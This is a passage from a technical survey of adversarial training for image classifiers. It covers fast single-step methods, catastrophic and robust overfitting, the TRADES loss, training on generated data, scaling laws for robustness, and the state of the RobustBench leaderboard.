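Researchers also tried to make robust training faster. Training with a k-step PGD attack takes k + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, compared with one pair in ordinary training. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), Mądry's CIFAR-10 training took about four days on one GPU. Another team had used 128 GPUs to train on ImageNet with a 30-step attack, which takes 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

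PGD training wastes much of its computation. A backward pass works from the loss towards the input, so it can produce gradients for both the weights and the pixels. PGD training uses only the pixel gradient to build the attack and only the weight gradient to update the network.

### Free training

Shafahi and colleagues used both gradients from every pass. Their "free" training works as follows:

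1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images, and run the network forward and backward.
2. Update the weights with the gradient for θ.
3. Update the perturbation with the pixel gradient from the same pass: δ ← clip(δ + ε·sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε).
4. Do this m times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and keep δ as the starting point.

Dividing the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m keeps the total computation equal to that of ordinary training. But the network then trains on the same images m times in a row, which lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 this accuracy fell from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10.

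Free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The resulting network classified 46.3% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 45.5% for the PGD-trained network. On ImageNet, free training took under 50 hours on four GPUs and produced a network with 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255. At ε = 4/255, free training reached 31.8%, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long.

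### Attacking through the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, started from the observation that a perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. Let f₀ be that layer, and let p be the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the perturbation is

p · ∇f₀(x + δ)

Computing p requires a full pass through the network, but the second factor involves only the first layer. YOPO therefore computes p once, holds it fixed for n attack steps, then recomputes it. After m rounds, this gives m × n attack steps with only m full passes. Holding p fixed would be exact if the later layers were linear around the image. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) gave a convergence analysis that treats the gradients computed with a fixed p as approximations of the true ones.

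Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide 34-layer network:

| Training | Unperturbed | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 90.1% | 39.2% | 1,134 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO, m = 5, n = 3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |
| YOPO, m = 3, n = 5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |

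YOPO with m = 5 was 5.7 times as fast as ten-step PGD. The frozen gradient accounts for a factor of 2.2, because YOPO needs about five pairs of passes per batch and ten-step PGD needs 11. The rest came from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. Zhang and colleagues argued that YOPO converges in fewer epochs because it also uses the intermediate perturbations to update the weights. YOPO's lead over free training was small, and Shafahi and colleagues also reached 48.0% with the same network and batch size.

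### One step from a random start

Both methods kept several attack steps because researchers believed that one was not enough. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had no robustness to PGD, and an earlier attempt on ImageNet had failed in the same way. Shafahi and colleagues treated it as settled that training on single-step attacks gives no robustness to PGD, even when the step starts from a random point.

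Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it could. For each batch, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Take one step: δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε), with α = 1.25ε.
3. Update the weights on x + δ.

Fast adversarial training takes two forward and backward passes per update. Training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD attack at ε = 8/255 took 6 minutes, and training an ImageNet network to 43% at ε = 2/255 took 12 hours. Free training had needed about 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet to reach the same accuracy.

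The single step accounts for only part of the speed-up on CIFAR-10. Wong, Rice and Kolter also used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that allows far fewer epochs, both of which speed up PGD training too. The single step itself needs a quarter as many passes as seven-step PGD.

The network's robustness was the more surprising result, because earlier attempts at single-step training had failed. Free training was already close to this algorithm, though no one had noticed, because it also takes full-size FGSM steps from a non-zero start, the perturbation left over from the previous batch. Wong, Rice and Kolter suggested that those earlier attempts failed because of a sudden breakdown during training, which they named catastrophic overfitting. A network could gain robustness and then lose it, so researchers who tested only the finished network saw 0% robust accuracy. The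 random start delayed or prevented the breakdown, and stopping early could preserve the robustness gained before it.

### What the collapse looks like

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded catastrophic overfitting in detail for plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Accuracy under FGSM stayed high, so the fall was not visible in the training loop. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that it took about 75 batches. In another run, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% over 100 batches while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%.

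This differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data declines slowly over many epochs. One sign of this failure is that the finished network can be more accurate under FGSM than on unperturbed images, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network was in 2017.

Weak attacks can miss the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the network. The collapsed network therefore masks its gradients, much like the defences broken in 2018.

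Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255 and varied the length of the FGSM step. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learnt to give the right answer near the distance at which the training attack lands, but had become wrong at points between the original image and that distance. FGSM jumps over those points, while PGD finds them because it takes smaller steps.

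### Local linearity and GradAlign

FGSM treats the loss as linear, so it works only if the gradient points in roughly the same direction throughout the ball as it does at the image. If the direction changes, FGSM picks a point where the loss is not at its highest. Training then lowers the loss at that point but can let it rise elsewhere, which makes the loss even less linear and the next FGSM attack even weaker.

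Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) proposed to prevent this by keeping the loss close to linear. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random point in the ball, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the loss is linear across the ball, because the gradients are then identical, and it rises to λ when the gradients are at right angles.

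They also disputed the role of the random start. They argued that randomness itself does not prevent the collapse, and that the start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. Training with a random start does collapse at larger ε. The perturbation is also smaller on average. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by ε. With a uniform start and a step of 1.25ε, the unclipped change in the direction of the step is uniformly distributed between 0.25ε and 2.25ε, if the starting noise is unrelated to the gradient's sign. Clipping reduces anything above ε to ε, which makes the average change about 0.86ε.

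GradAlign is slow because its penalty is computed from gradients. Reducing the penalty means differentiating those gradients, which requires a second backward pass through the first one. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed GradAlign at 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 1,902 for FGSM with a random start. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than the multi-step training it was meant to replace, which took about 28,600.

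N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this overhead. It draws the starting noise from a wider range, typically −2ε to 2ε, takes an FGSM step of size ε from there, and does not clip the result to the ball. By the same calculation as before, pixels move by 1.25ε on average. This perturbation is larger than FGSM's, yet N-FGSM is much more stable, so shrinking the perturbation is not the only way to avoid the collapse. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao found that N-FGSM reached 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for GradAlign, in about a third of the time.

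### Three explanations from 2025 and 2026

Local linearity describes how the attack fails, but it does not say what changes inside the network. Three more recent explanations try to.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network loses features that several classes share, such as wheels for cars and trucks. For each class, they measured how much each last-layer feature contributed to the class's logit on adversarial examples. They then compared these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. In fast training, this score rose until the network was at its most robust, then dropped to 2.1 after the collapse. In multi-step training, where robust overfitting causes a much milder decline in robustness, the score fell only from 25.6 to 9.0.

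The drop is evidence against the idea that a collapsed network keeps its robust features and only masks its gradients. But the score is computed on adversarial examples, so it may fall just because those examples now fool the network. Wei and colleagues compared three stages of training but did not test whether preserving the shared features would prevent a collapse, so their evidence is correlational.

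A second explanation is that the collapse works like a backdoor, a hidden pattern planted in training images so that the network responds to the pattern instead of the content. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation through a separate pathway. That would explain why the network can do better on FGSM examples than on clean images.

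Their main experiments were on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, where FGSM with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD:

- They kept a running average of the perturbation for each class, and penalised the network when new perturbations resembled it. Training no longer collapsed, and accuracy under PGD ended at 34%.
- They trained collapsed networks for one epoch on clean images and then returned to FGSM training. Robustness came back, although the collapse tended to recur.
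- They penalised weights that were far from the typical size in their layer. All three runs stayed stable and ended at about 36%. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the weights did not prevent the collapse.

The second experiment shows that the collapse does no lasting damage, and the third suggests that a few extreme weights matter more than large weights in general. The first is the most direct test of the backdoor idea, but a penalty that makes perturbations less uniform might also work for other reasons. One of Zhao and colleagues' own measurements fits the idea poorly. After the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, but patterns that reveal the class should be easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that the revealing pattern is only a weak component of the perturbation. In the same tests, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, although its designers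 had aimed it particularly at large perturbations.

Pan explains the collapse through the network's weights. Pan saved an exponential moving average of the weights, a running average in which recent values count most. The network with averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the 100 batches in which the current network collapsed. Pan then measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. The loss under the training attack changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness.

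When the collapse begins, losing robustness barely improves the fit to the training objective, so a much better fit cannot be the reason for the collapse. The objective also does equally little to push the weights back. Pan describes the change as a sideways drift that barely affects the loss.

The remedy resets the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan chose this threshold because healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run heading for collapse, a threshold of 8 gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.9%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch instead gave 50.0%, so the benefit comes from the reset itself.

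However, the argument has a gap. Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training, where the remedy fails because the average eventually drifts too. The drift there therefore seems to have a consistent direction, unlike random wandering along a flat path. The remedy does work for a training method with extra terms that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close together.

The three accounts are mostly compatible because they describe different things (features, perturbations and weights). The backdoor account may better explain what the network learns once the attack has failed, and the drift account may better explain how the failure begins. Pan also found that the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. This agrees with the older explanation based on local linearity, but none of the three accounts shows why the gradient starts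 to change direction.

### Adapting the step to the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues found a way to monitor this turning with almost no extra computation. Single-step training already computes the gradient at the starting point to build the attack. When it updates the weights, it can also obtain the gradient at the attacked image by extending the backward pass to the pixels. The cosine between the two gradients, which they call PertAlign, measures the same kind of misalignment that GradAlign penalises. In one run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

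Their training method, SORA, uses these gradients to choose the length of the step. Let v be the slope of the loss at the attacked image, measured along the attack direction, divided by the slope at the start. If the slope changes steadily, then after a step α₀ it has gone from 1 to v, and it reaches zero at

α* = α₀ / (1 − v)

The loss is highest there, so a longer step would overshoot. SORA sets α₀ to 0.02 and limits the step to 2ε. If v = 0.5, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. If v = 0.9, the formula gives 0.2, so the step is capped at 2ε. To avoid extra passes, SORA estimates v from earlier batches, and it gives each pixel a random step between 0 and α*.

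On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its limit for almost the whole run, which suggests that the loss was close to linear there. The difference appeared on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where N-FGSM kept 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA kept 35.5%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM kept 15.5% and SORA 18.6%. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for SORA throughout. They searched for better settings for the other methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

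The SORA paper attributes the collapse partly to perturbations that are too uniform, but its ablation supports this explanation less than it supports the adaptive step length. Removing the random step sizes lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step length lowered it to 17.2%.

### Starting with ordinary training

Another way to save time is to skip the attack early in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, trained networks on clean images for 20 of 100 epochs and used multi-step adversarial training for the rest. This reduced training time by about 17%, close to the 17.5% of passes saved by skipping a seven-step attack for a fifth of the epochs.

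On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 70.2% to 73.0%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 36.2%. Networks became robust within a few epochs of the switch to adversarial training, presumably because they already had useful features to adapt. The clean phase must be short, because robust accuracy fell from 40.1% to 36.8% when it took up half of the epochs.

The reduction in computation is modest. The baseline was also weak, since PGD training reaches at least 44% accuracy under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's tests on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues did not combine their first phase with single-step training. The reduction there would be smaller, because skipping the attack for a fifth of the epochs would remove only a tenth of the passes.

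### A like-for-like comparison

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare, because they use different networks, schedules and data. Pan and Yao therefore put more than twenty methods into one codebase. They trained each for 100 epochs with networks of the same size (ResNet-18 or a close variant), allowed no extra data, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Accuracies below are under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and time and memory are for CIFAR-10:

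| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 | 1.30 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 | 1.39 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 | 1.39 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 | 1.39 |
| Free | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 33 | 1.40 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 | 2.01 |
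| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 | 1.39 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% | 30 | 1.95 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 | 1.90 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 | 1.40 |

FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty that makes training converge more smoothly. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information from the way it builds perturbations. Pan and Yao helped design LIET, but they have released the code and results for others to check.

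The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods match or surpass PGD training, and these methods easily do so against the first row. But the fast methods all use weight averaging, so the second row is the fair comparison, and they roughly match it. LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10, a quarter of a point behind on CIFAR-100 and a tenth of a point ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. These differences are not much larger than the variation between seeds.

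Some methods save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information stored in earlier epochs, nearly matches LIET's accuracy but needs 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM. Others are unreliable. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start varied by more than 5 points between seeds, and ELLE varied by 25. NuAT was the benchmark's best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst on both harder datasets.

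Pan later used the same protocol to test the method that resets weights to their average. The method reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10, matching averaged PGD training, and did slightly better than it on CIFAR-100 (27.2%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.5%). Each run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD, but the method's penalties had to be weighted differently for each dataset.

### The remaining gap

On small images at ε = 8/255, the best fast methods nearly match the accuracy of PGD training, but they are slower than the first single-step algorithm. LIET takes 33–40% of the time of PGD training, and Pan's method takes about half. Among methods that take roughly a quarter of the time, FGSM-RS-CS has the best result on CIFAR-10, at 48.6%, which is nearly 2 points behind.

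It is less clear how far these results extend. The benchmark uses small networks, while the strongest CIFAR-10 models use much larger ones and large amounts of synthetic data. The failures on PathMNIST show that a method can look dependable on the usual datasets but lose nearly all its robustness on another.

Multi-step training is also still safer for someone who can do only one run. Pan saw no collapse in four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset, but calculated that this result is statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run of the underlying method, PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared, so the check that triggers the reset would not have detected the failure.

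## Robust overfitting, synthetic data and scale, 2019–2026

The fast methods were designed to match PGD training, which produced models that classified only about half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. By 2019 several papers had reported higher accuracy on attacked images from new losses and architectures. Much of that improvement turned out to depend on when training stopped.

### Robust overfitting

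A deep network's test error usually keeps falling or levels off even after the network has fitted every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error can rise during adversarial training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust test error throughout. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the error under ten-step PGD reached a low of 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

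They named this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it happens even when the training attack remains strong. It appeared on all four datasets they tried:

| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

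The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best on held-out images. With 1,000 training images held out, a small CIFAR-10 network reached 46.9% robust error. Choosing the version by its test-set performance gave 46.7%, so using the held-out images worked almost as well.

Early stopping also accounted for most of the progress researchers had claimed since 2017. TRADES, the best-known new method, had a reported error of 43.4%, which appeared to be a large improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end, the error rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6%. They then stopped plain PGD training early and tested it with the architecture and attack from the TRADES paper. Its error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the figure reported for TRADES.

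Other standard remedies did worse than early stopping. Penalising the weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images all left the final robust error between 48.8% and 55.2%. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the error curve smoother but raised its minimum. Wider networks had lower robust error both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone, reducing the error to 40.2%.

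### The TRADES loss

Although early stopping removed its apparent lead, TRADES became the usual loss for the best CIFAR-10 models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based it on a simple decomposition. A network fails on an image under attack for one of two reasons. Either it already misclassifies the unperturbed image (a natural error), or it classifies that image correctly but some allowed perturbation changes the answer (a boundary error). No image falls into both groups, so

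robust error = natural error + boundary error

The loss has a term for each:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ Δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(x) log( pᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x + δ) ), which is zero when p(x) and p(x + δ) are identical. PGD searches for the perturbation δ that maximises the divergence.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. It classifies both images correctly, and the first term is 0.11. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.23, so with β = 5 the second term adds 1.13. Training therefore pushes the decision boundary away from the image even though the attack hasn't changed the predicted class.

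A larger β gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy on unperturbed images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised β from 2 to 6 on a network trained with many generated images. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 95.2% to 93.1% with no gain in robustness, as accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

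With two classes, the two terms of TRADES are provably tight upper bounds on the two errors. *THAT* (2021) points out that this result does not extend to many classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the many very unlikely classes can dominate the divergence.

The second term does not contain the label y. A network can therefore learn stability from images that nobody has labelled.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated ones

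Two groups tried adding unlabeled images to robust training in 2019. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues took their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. Most of that collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "not CIFAR-10" and kept the 50,000 best-scoring images for each of the ten real classes. They labeled these 500,000 images with an ordinary network's predictions, then trained a robust network on them and the original 50,000 images.

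The resulting network has 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.4 points more than a larger network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. When the team used the same extra images for ordinary training, accuracy on unperturbed images improved by only 0.4 points. One would expect this difference if robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, as Schmidt and colleagues had argued. The other group's method, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), reached 56.0% under AutoAttack.

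The extra photographs had to resemble the original ones. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) gained 1.8 points by increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000. But as they took more images from the collection, a smaller share belonged to a CIFAR-10 class.

Generated images avoid this limit. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues trained on 100 million images produced by generative models. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used 50 million images from a newer diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps.

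These are the RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In the network names, WRN stands for WideResNet, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

| Training | Extra images | Network | Unperturbed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | None | WRN-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | None | WRN-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD, stopped early | None | WRN-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
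| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | WRN-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Unlabelled photographs | WRN-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The last four rows use networks of the same size, so they show the effect of the data most fairly. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose along with robust accuracy, which suggests that much of the trade-off between them on CIFAR-10 came from having too few training images.

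The result for generated images is surprising at first, because the diffusion model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Together, the generator and classifier still learn from only 50,000 real examples, and Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to any learner with that many examples. The generated images therefore cannot have added information about photographs that was missing from CIFAR-10, except through assumptions built into the generator's design. Earlier training must have failed to extract much of the information in the 50,000 images. This weakens the view that CIFAR-10 was simply too small for robust learning, but it does not contradict the lower bound.

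Generated images can replace the real ones. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, on different mixtures of real and generated images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, it scored 56.9% with real images only, 73.6% with generated images only, and 73.8% with nine generated images to each real one. They used the final version of each network, without early stopping, and obtained some of the best results to date. Robust overfitting seems to matter much less when the network rarely sees the same image twice.

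### Scaling laws for robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated how far more data and larger networks could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. It used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of three generators. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The seven sets of images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. Networks generally saw each image once, so that the fit would reflect the value of an additional image.

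The team fitted the results in three ways. The first took the lowest loss reached at each level of computation and drew a power law through those points. This cannot predict a limit, so the second used a formula with a constant term:

loss = A/Nᵖ + B(1 + FID)ʳ/D^q + E(1 + FID)ˢ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third remains no matter how large N and D become, but better images reduce it. The team fitted A, B, E, p and q to 40 runs on the best images, then fitted r and s to runs on three poorer sets. The formula also predicted the losses on two held-out sets, but it fitted the worst images badly. The third method therefore allowed for poor data causing overfitting sooner, which made it accurate on all seven sets.

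Training a WideResNet in this way takes about 7,822·N·D floating-point operations (FLOPs). For language models, the usual estimate is 6·N·D. The difference arises partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, and partly because every training image needs a ten-step attack. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of computation C gives

best N ∝ C^0.48 and best D ∝ C^0.52

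With a hundred times the computation, one should use a network about nine times larger and eleven times as many images.

All three methods indicated that the previous record-holding network, Wang, Pang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the previous record. Their largest network, a WRN-94-16, processed 500 million images in training, of which 300 million were distinct generated ones. It reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on unperturbed images.

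The team predicts that even with unlimited images of perfect quality, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is also its estimate of human performance. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024. The team's record network needed just over 10²¹ FLOPs.

The estimate for human-level accuracy extrapolates nearly ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest run used for the fit, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the team's own formula. The fit also describes only one recipe. A vision transformer trained by Wu and colleagues needed 21.9 billion FLOPs to process an image, compared with 38.8 billion for the WRN-70-16, and was 0.6 points more accurate after the same number of epochs. The scaling laws are good evidence that enlarging WideResNets will not solve the problem with any feasible amount of compute, but much weaker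 evidence about other architectures or training algorithms.

### When the attack fools people too

The predicted limit could be an artefact of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images directly. AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions.

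The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. If they had classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is 85.3%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning that their original class was no longer recognisable. For 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network.

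The predicted plateau closely matches the human figure, which is suggestive, but the human figure is rough. The raters were few and belonged to the team. They also mislabelled about one in ten of the unattacked originals, so around a third of their error rate was there before the attack. The attacks targeted a network, though, and an attack designed against the raters might have fooled them more often.

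### What the benchmark can still measure

The study shows that changing each pixel by 8/255 can alter what some of CIFAR-10's tiny images depict, which the usual threat model assumes never happens. This was hard to see while models were weak, because the perturbations that fooled them looked like faint static. To fool a robust network, an attack often has to draw features of another class.

Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark goes too far if it means that no classifier could achieve it. Given the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes, a classifier could in principle give every perturbed version of the training images its original label. But it would have to disagree with people about what the invalid images show, so the last few points of the benchmark are a poor goal.

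The flaw explains only a small part of the current gap. With the invalid images removed, the best network's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate rises from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the difference between them stays at about 17 points. Removing the invalid images permanently is awkward because AutoAttack makes different images for each network, so people would have to check them again for every new record.

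A more familiar weakness of the leaderboard is that its AutoAttack results can overstate robustness. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table included a version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in features. This version had 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, apparently a record. An attack that used BPDA to bypass MeanSparse reduced this to 73.1%, below the original network's 73.7%. RobustBench records the same reversal for another CIFAR-10 network, where an apparent gain of 1 point became a loss of 2.1 points, and its CIFAR-100 table shows a third case. The leaderboard ranks entries by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so the MeanSparse version ranked second.

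### The current leaders

Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, but Wu and colleagues had already reported higher robust accuracy for a model not listed there. Their large vision transformer reached 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.8% on unperturbed images. It trained for 10,000 epochs, equivalent to 500 million images, the same number as the WRN-94-16. On CIFAR-100 it reached 44.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.7% for the leaderboard's best entry, from Wang, Pang and colleagues.

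The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.0%, at the smaller ε of 4/255, up from a previous best of 59.6%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, after training a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images.

Full adversarial training at that scale would have required too much computation, so their method, AdvXL, has two stages. The network first trains for a long time on shrunken images with an attack of one or two steps, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. The second stage raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption,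 using a pretrained language encoder.

Larger models and more training data helped most in combination. On the standard 1.3 million ImageNet images, going from a large transformer to a huge one improved accuracy under PGD by 0.2 points. With a training set ten times larger, the same change improved it by 2.2 points. AdvXL was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, but it also reached 70.4% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, 14 points above the best earlier model of that kind.

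Large datasets improve robustness much less on their own. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, mostly without adversarial training. Their attacks were visible changes to images, such as geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style, made without access to the model. The attacks' success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. The larger models also tended to have more data, so these figures partly measure the same thing.

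The formula fit the data loosely. It predicts an attack success rate of about 30% for DINOv2-G, a model trained without labels on carefully selected photographs, based on its roughly 142 million training images. The actual rate was 10.3%, the lowest of any tested. Models trained on 155 times as many web images did no better. Six people who classified masked images from ten distinct classes stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest masks, while the accuracy of most models tested on the same task fell sharply.

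### Using the diffusion model's features

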